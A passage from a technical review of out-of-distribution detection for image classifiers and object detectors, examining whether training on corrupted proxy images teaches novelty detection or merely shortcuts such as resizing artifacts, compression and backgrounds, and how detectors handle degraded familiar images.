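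Some background boxes may contain unfamiliar objects that the object detector missed, so a perfect score could differ slightly from 50%. The backgrounds also clearly differ for BDD100K, which shows roads, while the OOD sets show kitchens and fields. This difference is a weaker explanation for deviations from 50% on PASCAL-VOC, which consists of everyday photographs like the OOD sets.

Lee and colleagues also removed the difference between datasets by taking the familiar objects, which belonged to PASCAL-VOC classes, from MS-COCO pictures. The unfamiliar objects came from MS-COCO as before. SAFE's AUROC fell by 28.4 points, to close to chance, while the other nine scores they tested, including VOS, changed by at most 3.4 points. At least in this pairing, SAFE had learned to recognise pictures from another collection, and hardly anything about new objects. They used the published discriminator,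 which was trained on gradient perturbations, so the version trained on random noise remains untested.

PLUM averages the last backbone layer's features inside the box, scales the result to length one, and measures its distance to the nearest familiar class,

min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c),

where z is the scaled feature vector, μ_c is the average for class c, and Σ is a covariance matrix that gives less weight to directions in which familiar objects vary a lot. PLUM then ranks this distance only among familiar boxes of similar size, and treats boxes cut off by the edge of the picture separately. Without this last step, average AUROC on PASCAL-VOC falls from 93.0% to 74.2%, because distances for small and large boxes are not comparable.

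PLUM has a higher AUROC than SAFE in all four pairings with Faster R-CNN, although SAFE has a lower FPR95 in two of them. The comparison is not quite fair to SAFE, since the ranking by box size could also improve SAFE's scores. Still, PLUM, which uses no proxies, is now the stronger baseline on this benchmark.

### Do fixed features prevent memorisation?

The classifier that Hendrycks and colleagues trained on noisy images memorised the noise. Wilson and colleagues' discriminator also trained on noise but beat VOS in three of the four pairings, possibly because its backbone was frozen. When all the weights can change, any layer can learn to detect the noise directly, and the outlier loss encourages this. A frozen backbone keeps the features it learned for finding objects, so the discriminator can detect noise only through its effect on those features. If an unfamiliar object affects them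 in a similar way, it will also get a high score.

Features for finding objects include fine edges and textures, especially in the early layers, and noise changes these directly. The discriminator may therefore be able to detect noise from features the backbone already has. Lee and colleagues' results on background boxes show that freezing the network did not prevent a shortcut, even if it prevented the network from learning one.

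No experiment in these papers isolates the effect of freezing. That would require two runs with the same noise, photographs, loss and test sets, one with a frozen backbone and one with a trainable one. Wilson and colleagues always froze the network and Hendrycks and colleagues trained theirs, but the two studies also differ in task, image size and test sets, so comparing their results can't isolate the effect either.

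The evidence on which fixed features to use is better. When Lee and colleagues applied PLUM's distance to different layers of the PASCAL-VOC network, average AUROC rose from 86.8% in an early backbone stage to 93.0% in the last one. It fell to between 60% and 77% in the final layers, which the network builds only for the familiar classes and which are not trained to keep information about anything else. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection* (2024) tested the layers SAFE uses on laser scans and found that they did significantly worse than later layers, which contain more information about what the object is. A discriminator limited to deep backbone layers might therefore rely less on grain, but it would also be less sensitive to the faint noise that worked best in training.

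Researchers can also corrupt extracted features instead of images. In *Deep Feature Deblurring Diffusion for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Objects*, Wu, Chen and Deng (2023) gradually apply Gaussian blur to features to make outliers close to the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar objects. These outliers have no pixel grain for a detector to memorise, but they may have other regularities.

### Large pretrained models

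The fixed network can be one that someone else trained, such as a large vision model. These models learn general features from huge image collections, and those features may already separate familiar from unfamiliar objects. *Equipping Vision Foundation Model with Mixture of Experts for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) compared six such models without any further training. DINOv2, which learns from images without labels, did best by a large margin. Its outlier score was the distance from a new image's features to the nearest familiar ones. Models that learn from images with captions often failed when the classes were very similar.

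For object detection, the 2026 method *UNI-OOD* uses a model trained on images and text to judge whether single objects, as well as whole images, are out-of-distribution. It names RUNA, which also uses such a model, as the previous best method.

None of these methods trains a discriminator on corrupted copies, so they don't show whether corruption would add anything to such strong features. It might add little, because DINOv2 learned partly by matching differently cropped, recoloured and blurred versions of the same picture, which should make its features less sensitive to these changes. A discriminator would then have less corruption to memorise, but also a weaker signal to learn from. It would be worth training only if it beat the plain distance score, which needs no proxies and no choice of noise strength.

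The closest recent experiment, *SAFECAST* (2026), trains a small probe to detect when large robot-control models are failing, using perturbed versions of the robot's task. The main experiments add a distracting object to the scene or rephrase the command. Training on a much wider range of visual and verbal perturbations generally gave worse results than using just these two, although one measure improved for one of the two models. Mixing many corruptions helped small classifiers a lot, but this result is a reason to doubt that the benefit will carry over to probes on large models. The evidence is indirect, because the probe detects task failures rather than unfamiliar objects.

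## Do the test scores measure novelty or image processing?

SAFE could largely distinguish one photo collection from another by the backgrounds alone. The small images that researchers use to test classifiers contain an even simpler clue. Most began as large photographs, and the program that shrank or cropped them to match CIFAR-10's 32 × 32 pixels left traces. A detector trained on corrupted images may respond to these traces and score well without recognising anything new in the picture.

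### How careless resizing leaves traces

The most widely used sets come from *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, the 2017 paper that introduced the ODIN detector. The ODIN team took 10,000 test images of objects from Tiny ImageNet and 10,000 of scenes from LSUN, and made two 32 × 32 versions of each set, one randomly cropped and one resized. They also shrank all 8,925 images in iSUN, another collection of scenes. Many later researchers downloaded the processed files.

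To shrink a picture from 256 pixels across to 32, a program should replace each 8 × 8 block by its average. If it instead keeps only every eighth pixel in each direction, it can create false patterns. Suppose the picture shows a fence whose stripes repeat every nine pixels, about 28 times across the picture. The pattern shifts by one ninth of a repeat between one kept pixel and the next, so the small picture shows three or four broad stripes that were never there. This effect, called aliasing, also turns grass and gravel into speckle. Averaging first would cut the false stripes to an eighth of their strength and weaken random grain by the same factor.

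In 2020, Tack and colleagues reported that the resized scenes and objects contain artificial noise, which they blamed on an incorrect resizing procedure. They don't say which step went wrong, but skipping the averaging would produce this kind of noise.

The cropped sets have a different flaw. *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019), an earlier paper by Techapanurak, Okatani and a colleague, points out that the downloadable crops have a black frame two pixels wide. Removing the frame lowered ODIN's AUROC on cropped scenes from 94.7% to 87.9%, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar data. But on another network, removing it raised the AUROC of a detector based on feature distances from 80.5% to 91.1%. Traces of image processing can therefore make novel images harder to detect as well as easier.

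### A detector that knows nothing about objects

Tack and colleagues showed how obvious the resizing traces are with a score that involves no neural network. They add up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)²,

and measure how far this total is from the average for the training images. Both unusually rough and unusually smooth images get a high score. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its AUROC was 95.7% on the resized scenes and 90.5% on the resized objects, which is better than an ordinary trained classifier.

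They then made new versions of both sets with the standard resizing function in PyTorch, a common software library. On these, the smoothness score did about as well as guessing. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Detector (CIFAR-10 is familiar) | Scenes, original | Scenes, corrected | Objects, original | Objects, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness score | 95.7% | 44.1% | 90.5% | 52.8% |
| Rotation prediction, no class labels | 89.2% | 77.7% | 90.5% | 83.2% |
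| CSI, no class labels | 97.5% | 90.3% | 97.6% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary classifier | 90.7% | 87.5% | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| CSI with class labels | 96.3% | 92.1% | 96.2% | 92.4% |

Every trained detector still does far better than chance on the corrected images, so they were not just detecting speckle. The drop varies a lot between detectors, though, which changes their ranking. Rotation prediction beats the ordinary classifier by two points on the original images but loses by four on the corrected ones.

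Resizing may not explain all of the drops, because the corrected sets contain different pictures. Tack and colleagues drew the new object images from 26 ImageNet classes, whereas Tiny ImageNet has 200, and took the new scenes from LSUN's training images instead of its test images. The change in what the pictures show doesn't explain the collapse of the smoothness score as easily.

### Which studies of corrupted proxies use these sets

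- Techapanurak and colleagues used five of them among their eight test sets for CIFAR-100: the cropped and resized scenes, the cropped and resized objects, and iSUN. Nobody in these studies checked iSUN for traces, but the ODIN team shrank it for the same collection.
- Hebbalaguppe and colleagues based their main averages on the cropped and resized scenes and objects plus house numbers, so four of the five sets are suspect.
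- Ma and colleagues included resized scenes and objects among the collections on which corrupted images beat real photographs.
- Choi and Chung also tested on LSUN and Tiny ImageNet, but describe resizing all their datasets to 32 × 32 pixels. Their scores therefore depend on how their own program shrank the pictures.

The sets stayed in use after the correction. *Towards Reliable AI Model Deployments* (2023), which trains detectors on blended images, still includes the cropped and resized versions of both collections in its seven test sets.

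Techapanurak and colleagues' published figures allow a rough check of their graded labels. Leaving out the five suspect sets lowers average TNR from 86% to 66%. That is still well above the 44% for real outliers and 29% for ordinary training, so the flawed files can't account for the whole advantage. But the three remaining sets are not all good tests of novelty. One is house numbers, which the smoothness score detects with an AUROC of 86% when CIFAR-10 is the familiar set. Another is food photographs, which Techapanurak and colleagues shrank themselves. Only the third, CIFAR-10, was made in much the same way as the familiar CIFAR-100 images, and graded labels made detection worse on it.

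The ordinary classifier's results also hint at image processing. Without proxies, the suspect sets and CIFAR-10 were about equally hard, and their scores separated only after training on corrupted images. The training therefore taught the network to detect something present in the suspect sets but not in CIFAR-10. Processing traces are an obvious candidate, especially since elastic transformation, the best single corruption, leaves similar ones. But scenes also differ more from CIFAR-100 in content than CIFAR-10 does, so this evidence is not conclusive.

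The flaw mainly undermines the claim that averages above 90% measure detection of new classes, along with any ranking of corruptions based on those averages. It doesn't affect tests within a single collection, such as CSI's one-class tests, or the finding that graded labels preserve classification accuracy. A corruption-trained detector might still do well on the corrected sets, but none of the four studies above reports a score on them.

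### How narrowly networks learn a corruption

A trace can help a detector only if the detector responds to it, and a network may learn one kind of damage without learning others that look similar. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, using networks that sort images into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, car and chair. They trained a separate network from scratch on each of several distortions, then tested it on the others.

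Two of the distortions were salt-and-pepper noise, which turns randomly chosen pixels black or white, and uniform noise, which adds a random number from a fixed range to every pixel. The two look much alike to people. A network trained on one of them was better than human observers, or at least very accurate, on that noise, but was close to the chance level of 6% on the other.

Training on more distortions barely helped with unseen noise. Geirhos and colleagues trained two networks, each on every distortion except one of the two kinds of noise. Each network did well on its eight training distortions but classified only 11% to 14% of images correctly under the noise it had not seen. A network trained on that noise got over 70% right. The training included greyscale and low-contrast images, so unfamiliarity with missing colour or low contrast can't explain the failure.

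This test measured how well networks recognise objects through noise, whereas a detector only has to detect that something is wrong. Unfamiliar noise may make a network's output uncertain anyway. Still, the result makes it unlikely that training on noise teaches a general idea of "damaged", let alone "novel". It also means that a detector's failure to flag one type of corruption doesn't prove that it ignores all corruption, since it may have learned to detect another type.

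### The same confound in detectors of AI-generated images

Researchers who build detectors of AI-generated images found a closely related problem. The photographs and generated images that their detectors must tell apart often come in different file formats. *Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) surveyed six common datasets and found that, in each one, most or all of the real photographs had gone through JPEG compression, while the generated images were PNG files, a format that loses no information.

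They examined GenImage, a large dataset with images from eight generators. A standard network trained on it became much less accurate when they compressed the generated test images, even lightly. At JPEG quality 95, average accuracy was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Nearly all the errors were generated images classified as real.

This could mean that the network had learned to associate compression with real photographs, or that compression had erased the generator's traces. Grommelt and colleagues distinguished between these explanations by compressing photographs of real faces that had never been compressed before. Compression made these photographs look more real to the network, which the second explanation can't account for because they contained no generator's traces to erase.

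| Real photographs, saved as | Share judged real |
|---|---|
| PNG | 80.5% |
| JPEG, quality 95 | 94.8% |
| JPEG, quality 90 | 98.9% |
| JPEG, quality 60 | 100.0% |

Image size was a second clue. Each generator produces pictures of a fixed size, and detectors made more mistakes on real photographs of about the same size as the fakes they had trained on.

Grommelt and colleagues then removed both differences from the training data. They used only photographs with JPEG quality 96 and sizes similar to those of the generated images, and compressed the generated images to the same quality. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000. Average accuracy across all the generators nevertheless rose from 71.7% to 82.7%, and from 74.1% to 85.8% with a second network design. Part of the gain may come from a change to the test, because they also compressed the PNG test images for the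 new detectors. In one case, where the old score had been inflated, accuracy fell by about seven points. That detector was trained on images from Stable Diffusion and tested on images from Wukong, which generates images of the same size.

Random compression during training does not fully solve the problem, because it compresses the photographs a second time and the generated images only once. A network can learn to recognise this difference too.

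Later work has adopted such controls. *Zero-Shot Detection of AI-Generated Images* (2024) reports results separately for datasets with compressed and uncompressed photographs. *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection* (2024) tests on a version of GenImage with 5,000 real and 5,000 fake images, whose fakes have about the same compression as the photographs. It also uses fakes generated from descriptions of real photographs, so that the real and fake images show the same things.

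Researchers can remove the difference in compression between real and generated images because it is accidental. They can't remove the difference in processing when they train a detector on corrupted proxies, such as blurred copies, because that difference is the whole training signal. They have to control for it in the test instead.

### A test with four groups

The ideal discriminator between clean and corrupted images can ignore content altogether, so a useful test must vary content and corruption separately. For the cat-and-dog classifier, it could work like this:

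1. Collect photographs of cats, dogs and foxes from one source, with the same original size and format.
2. Shrink all of them with the same program.
3. Make a noisy copy of every picture, using the same noise for the foxes as for the cats and dogs.
4. Save all four groups in the same lossless format, and compare the detector's scores.

The made-up average scores below show what different detectors would produce.

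| What the detector responds to | Clean cats and dogs | Noisy cats and dogs | Clean foxes | Noisy foxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New content only | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Noise only | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Both, added together | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Either one, with no further increase for both | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

A test on badly resized scenes compares only the first column with the last. All four detectors have the same averages in those two columns, 0.1 and 0.8, so the test can't distinguish between them.

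The most informative comparisons are between foxes and familiar animals in pictures of the same quality. A detector of new content has a high AUROC both on clean foxes against clean cats and dogs and on noisy foxes against noisy cats and dogs, while a detector of noise gets 50% on both. The detector in the last row does well on the clean pictures but gets about 50% on the noisy ones. With 1,000 pictures in each group, an AUROC of 50% has a standard error of 1.3 points, so even a weak response to content would be detectable.

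The noise should be mild enough for an ordinary classifier to still recognise the cats, since otherwise a detector couldn't be expected to recognise the foxes. Given the results of Geirhos and colleagues, the test should include both the corruption used in training and others the detector has never seen. Bad resizing would be a good extra corruption because it would show directly how much of a score comes from aliasing. It requires large originals of the familiar images, which ImageNet has and CIFAR does not.

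The same test should be run on an ordinary classifier, because corruption can raise outlier scores even without training on proxies. Only the difference between the detector's scores and that classifier's scores can be attributed to the proxies.

### Benchmarks that come close

*Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Mukhoti, Lin and colleagues, 2023) defined nearly the same four groups, based on whether an image looks like the training data and whether it has the same meaning. "Shifted" images look different but have a familiar meaning, "near" images look similar but have a new meaning, and "far" images differ in both.

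Generators produce the shifted and near images. Meaning is measured by how much several classifiers disagree, calculated as the entropy of their averaged prediction minus the average entropy of their individual predictions. With two classifiers, the result is 0.69 if one gives "cat" a probability of 1 and the other gives "dog" a probability of 1, and 0 if both give each label 0.5. The generator of near images learns to make this disagreement large while keeping the images visually close to the familiar ones.

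Leading detectors did consistently worse on these images than on standard test sets, where a vision transformer had reached over 99.5% on CIFAR-10 against house numbers. But the near and shifted images come from two different generators, while the familiar ones are photographs, so a detector sensitive to processing could pick up the generators' traces. Images also count as having "new meaning" when a set of classifiers disagrees about them, even though a person may not see a new object. The leading methods that Mukhoti and colleagues single out, vision transformers and groups of networks that vote, do not train on corrupted copies.

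*Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) introduced the BROAD benchmark, which has three of the four groups but no corrupted images of new classes. The familiar images come from ImageNet, the new classes come from three collections, and the corrupted images are familiar ones with strong blur, noise, snow or brightness.

With a ResNet-50, all 17 existing scores tested detected the corrupted familiar images better than the new classes. The largest class probability, for example, had an AUROC of 86.7% on corruptions and 67.3% on new classes. With a vision transformer, 14 of the 17 scores did better on the new classes. Even without training on proxies, scores from some networks detect corruption better than novelty, so the four-group test needs an ordinary classifier for comparison.

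Guille-Escuret and colleagues concentrated on methods that do not train on outliers, partly because training on them can overfit to one kind of shift. Their results include no corruption-trained detector either, but they did build a control that others could copy. They used photographs from MS-COCO to test detection of pictures with several familiar objects, then made a second set from the same source with only one familiar class per picture. Detection on the second set was close to chance, so the change of source could not explain the scores on the first.

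For corruption-trained detectors, there are partial results only for the clean half of the four-group test, from CSI's one-class tests on CIFAR-10. In those tests, pushing away noisy or blurred copies raised AUROC by just over a point. This is a real gain in detecting new content, but very small compared with the gains on the resized scenes. None of these studies compared noisy pictures of new classes with equally noisy pictures of familiar ones.

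## False alarms on degraded but familiar images

If training on blurred cats works as intended, the detector will reject new images of blurred cats. In the two-feature example from the theory section, the discriminator flagged 99% of noised familiar images at the threshold that let 95% of clean ones pass. This doesn't lower the detector's score on a test set of sharp photographs. But a camera in use shakes, fogs up and runs in bad light, and the detector will then flag objects the classifier was trained to recognize.

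In their paper on noisy proxies, Wilson and colleagues warn that the discriminator may flag familiar objects more often in use than in the published tests, because noise from an imperfect sensor can make those objects resemble the noisy ones it learned to reject. They partly blame dataset builders, who tend to leave out noisy and ambiguous pictures, and suggest adding such pictures so that users can tune a detector for realistic conditions. They do not say how much the false alarm rate would rise.

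### Should a blurred cat raise an alarm?

Researchers disagree about whether flagging a degraded but familiar image is an error. Those who want only new content flagged point out that machine learning aims to generalise beyond the training images, and that a detector which rejects every change in lighting defeats that aim. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *OpenOOD v1.5*, add that a person sorting dogs from cars would not call a blurry dog unknown. A system usually withholds its prediction when the detector raises an alarm, so a needless alarm can discard a correct one.

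Their best evidence is that detectors do badly when degraded familiar images count as familiar, a setting known as full-spectrum detection. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* tested a classifier of handwritten digits on images of letters. The usual test counts only handwritten digits from the same collection as familiar, while the full-spectrum test also counts digits from scanned post and photographed house numbers.

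| Outlier score | AUROC on letters, usual test | AUROC on letters, full-spectrum test |
|---|---|---|
| Largest class probability | 88.8% | 32.5% |
| Energy | 99.7% | 25.5% |

The energy score went from nearly perfect to far worse than guessing because it ranked digits in an unfamiliar style as more anomalous than letters in a familiar style. A score that used only the average and spread of each channel in the network's first layer reached 99.8% in the usual test. Those statistics describe style and hardly any content, so a detector can do well on that test without recognising letters.

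Some researchers want a warning about any shift because the classifier might give a wrong answer. Guille-Escuret and colleagues argue that flagging a badly damaged picture may be easier than classifying it correctly, and that many detectors run on top of a trained classifier without affecting its accuracy. Images with familiar content can also lead to dangerous mistakes. For example, a system that looks for dangerous objects could label a picture of a knife and a hat as "hat", although it knows both classes.

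Zhang and colleagues' results also support this side. On their full-spectrum version of ImageNet, which adds corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of familiar classes, an ordinary classifier got only 54% of the familiar images right, compared with 76% on the standard test images. A detector that flagged only new content would have missed all of these errors.

Guille-Escuret and colleagues found that the scores best at detecting corrupted images were also best at detecting the errors that corruption causes, and they suggest that users may not have to choose between the two aims. But their error test compares misclassified corrupted images with correctly classified clean ones. A detector that responds only to blur would do well on this test, because it would not have to distinguish blurred images that the classifier gets right from those it gets wrong.

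*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) describes a compromise called failure detection, in which a degraded familiar image counts as ID only if the classifier labels it correctly. The same blurred cat can then be ID for one classifier and OOD for another. *Laws of Learning Dynamics and the Core of Learners* (2026) reports behaviour close to this ideal. Its system, trained on CIFAR-10, accepts an image only when a measure of disagreement is below a fixed threshold. As corruption became more severe, the system rejected more images, and its answers on the accepted images stayed comparatively reliable. It had trouble ranking mild corruptions.

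Even within medicine, researchers still disagree about whether shifted or degraded images should count as OOD. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* counts chest X-rays from other hospitals as familiar, but *MARVEL* (2026) counts synthetically degraded medical images as OOD. *MARVEL* also tests whether a skin-lesion detector flags smartphone pictures of lesions, which it treats as a shifted domain.

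### What the alarms would consist of

Suppose a camera takes 100,000 frames, of which 5,000 are blurred and 100 show a novel object. These numbers are invented but plausible for a detector trained on blurred images as stand-in outliers.

| Frames | Number | Share flagged | Alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novel object | 100 | 80% | 80 |
| Familiar, blurred | 5,000 | 95% | 4,750 |
| Familiar, clean | 94,900 | 5% | 4,745 |

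Only 80 of the 9,575 alarms, or 0.84%, are for novel objects, so a person checking them would look at about 120 frames for each novel object found. If the detector flagged blurred frames no more often than clean ones, at 5%, the share of alarms that are for novel objects would rise to 1.6%. That would nearly halve the checking, but most alarms would still be false because clean frames are so common.

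Blur matters much more once the detector rarely flags clean frames. Suppose it flags only 0.1% of clean frames and still catches 80 novel objects. Novel objects then make up 1.6% of its alarms if it flags 95% of blurred frames, and 44% if it flags 0.1% of them.

The same detector is more useful to someone who wants a warning whenever the classifier may fail. If the classifier mislabels 2,000 of the 5,000 blurred frames, and the detector flags these at the same 95% rate, 1,900 more alarms become useful and the useful share of alarms rises from 0.84% to 21%. But the system also rejects 2,850 blurred frames that it would have classified correctly.

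### The cost in accuracy

Training on outliers can also make a classifier less accurate on degraded images. Li and colleagues tested CIFAR-10 classifiers on familiar classes from three other sets. STL-10 and CINIC-10 contain different photographs of these classes, and CIFAR-10-C applies 15 kinds of corruption to the original test images. Outlier exposure reduced accuracy by more than 10% across these sets.

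The outliers were real photographs from 597 ImageNet classes (TIN-597), so this experiment didn't test corrupted images as outliers. STL-10 and CINIC-10 also contain ImageNet photographs, and the classifier may partly have learned to give low confidence to anything that looks like a shrunken ImageNet picture. But that wouldn't explain the loss on CIFAR-10-C.

Corrupted proxies could hurt accuracy more, since they directly train the classifier to be undecided about blurred cats. But an undecided classifier can still be correct, for example if it gives "cat" 11% and each of the nine other classes slightly less than 10%. Testing whether accuracy falls would require repeating the experiment with corrupted copies in place of TIN-597 and measuring accuracy on corruptions both used and not used in training.

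This problem barely shows up in accuracy on clean images. When Zhang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with the same outliers and the same kind of network, its accuracy on clean images fell only from 95.1% to 94.6%.

### Accepting mild corruption as familiar

The most direct remedy is to give mildly corrupted images their true labels and use only severely corrupted ones as outliers. Graded labels do this by degrees. In the two-feature example, suppose mild noise gives familiar images a fine detail h drawn from N(2, 1), while the proxies have h drawn from N(4, 1). A discriminator trained with only clean images as familiar flags 64% of the mildly noisy images at the usual threshold. If half the familiar images in training are mildly noisy, and the threshold lets 95% of this mixture pass, the discriminator flags only 10% of the mildly noisy images.

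Unfortunately, the novel class with rough detail also has h drawn from N(2, 1), so the share of that class the detector catches falls from 64% to 10% as well. Accepting mild corruption removes false alarms, but something other than corrupted images has to make the detector sensitive to content.

One option is to use corruption only as augmentation, so that every altered image keeps its label, and to detect outliers with a separate score. Zhang and colleagues tested this with AugMix, which blends several randomly altered versions of a training image. The table gives results on their full-spectrum ImageNet test. SHE scores an image by comparing its features with a stored pattern for each class.

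| Training | Accuracy on familiar images | AUROC on similar new classes, largest probability | AUROC on similar new classes, SHE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 54.4% | 60.8% | 61.2% |
| AugMix | 57.5% | 63.1% | 69.7% |

AugMix improved both classification and detection, and raised accuracy on the standard test images from 76.2% to 77.6%. But the AUROC of SHE stayed at 83% on new images that differ more from the training classes. An AUROC of 70% is also still low for a system that has to find rare objects.

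In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained a classifier to identify diseases from photographs of apple leaves, using blur as augmentation, so blurred leaves kept their labels. Fine-tuning the classifier to give high energy to 1,600 real outliers, photographs unrelated to the leaves, raised AUROC on pictures of flowers from 42% to 95%, while balanced accuracy on the leaves fell only from 93.4% to 92.3%. Shah did not measure how often the detector flagged blurred leaves.

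Shah also describes SCONE, a method built for this problem. It trains on an unlabelled mixture of familiar, degraded and novel images, and uses an energy margin to keep the detector from rejecting degraded images of familiar classes. Shah could not test SCONE because any alteration stronger than the existing augmentation made the leaves unrecognisable.

### Subtracting the appearance

*Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* proposes to measure how unusual an image's style is and take this out of the score. Its familiarity score, SEM, is

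log p(x) − log p(xₙ),

where p(x) is the density of the network's final features, which mix content and style, and p(xₙ) is the density of the first-layer averages and spreads. If content and style are independent, the difference is the log density of the content alone. With made-up numbers, a clear cat might have −10 for the final features and −4 for style, a foggy cat −18 and −12, and a clear fox −18 and −4. The final features rate the foggy cat and the fox as equally strange. After subtraction, both cats score −6 and the fox −14.

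SEM had an AUROC of 96.7% on the letters in the full-spectrum test. Its gain was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where the familiar images included corrupted copies and pictures from ImageNet. There, its average AUROC on similar new classes was 75.7%, compared with 71.6% for the largest class probability.

Subtracting style can also remove too much. With chest X-rays as the familiar data, SEM's AUROC was 99.5% for detecting CT scans but only 52.5% for CIFAR-10's animals and vehicles. An animal photograph's style is so improbable for an X-ray that subtracting that improbability may also cancel the evidence that the content is wrong.

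SEM can also use proxies, in a fine-tuning step that trains its style score to separate familiar images from altered ones, such as blends of two pictures. Because SEM subtracts this score, the training helps the detector ignore such alterations. Adding the proxies raised average AUROC on letters and clothing from 87.4% to 88.5%.

Another option is to raise separate alarms for degraded images and new content. *Can Your Generative Model Detect Out-of-Distribution Covariate Shift?* (2024) trains a model, CovariateFlow, to detect degradation, which would leave new content to a second detector. A warning about image quality could then go to whoever maintains the camera. Detecting degradation is also difficult, however. On 200 ImageNet classes, the AUROC for altered contrast was 80% at the mildest severity and 88% at the strongest, but for altered brightness it was only 54% at the strongest.

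### Recognising new classes under corruption

Yoon and colleagues generated outliers that change a picture's content but keep its style. Classifiers trained on these outliers performed consistently well when corrupted and restyled ImageNet pictures counted as familiar. This fits the theory, since such outliers give the classifier less reason to treat style as a sign of novelty.

In November 2026, Wang (2026), in *Robust Generalized Category Discovery*, studied a harder task, which is to sort a collection of unlabelled images into known and new classes when an unknown share of them is corrupted in an unknown way. The method first works out what the corruption is:

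1. Measure noise, sharpness, contrast, saturation and brightness in each unlabelled image, and compute the share p of clean labelled images that look at least as unusual.
2. Estimate the corrupted share of the collection. About half of all clean images should have p above 0.5. If only 400 of 1,000 images do, the estimate is 1 − 400/500, or 20%.
3. Apply 18 kinds of corruption at five severities to the labelled images, and pick the combination that best matches the most unusual images in the collection.

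The program then applies that corruption to labelled images and trains the classifier to give them their original classes. Later in training, it does the same with images that it has confidently assigned to new classes. These copies are made in the same way as the proxies in earlier sections, but the classifier is trained to label a blurred cat as a cat instead of as an outlier.

Corruption lowers the accuracy of SimGCD, an existing method for this task. Wang's method recovered between 43% and 96% of the lost accuracy on five datasets, and more than 60% on four of them, with the largest gains on the corrupted images. It requires the total number of classes in advance, and it sorts a whole collection at once, so it can't directly replace an alarm on a live camera. It might also mistake a naturally smooth new class for blurred images of something else.

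### Evidence from real cameras and scanners

Most of the corruption in these studies is simulated, including Wang's. *Halt the Hallucination* (2026) tests "real-world noise" on CIFAR-100 images with artificial sensor faults, fog, low light and compression. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) simulates hardware faults with a corruption dataset and treats them as failures the detector should catch. Its average AUROC was 87.7%, and its AUROC on Gaussian noise was 94.9%.

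*ICONIC-444* (2026) comes closer to working conditions. Its 3.1 million images come from an industrial scanner that photographs objects in free fall, so some have natural motion blur, uneven light or dust. Its controlled tests, however, used images with added Gaussian noise. More noise generally made detection worse, but a score based on the distance to the nearest familiar images became better at detecting very different objects at the two highest noise levels. The X-rays from other hospitals and Shah's orchard photographs are also real, but neither experiment used a detector trained to reject corrupted copies.

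These are all tests on stored images, not field trials. A field trial would have to record whether each flagged frame showed a new object, a degraded familiar one or neither, and whether the classifier had been right. Missed objects would be harder to count. In the camera example, the detector misses 20 novel objects among about 90,000 unflagged frames, so a random check of 1,000 of those frames would usually find none. Researchers would have to put unfamiliar objects in front of the camera, in good and bad conditions.
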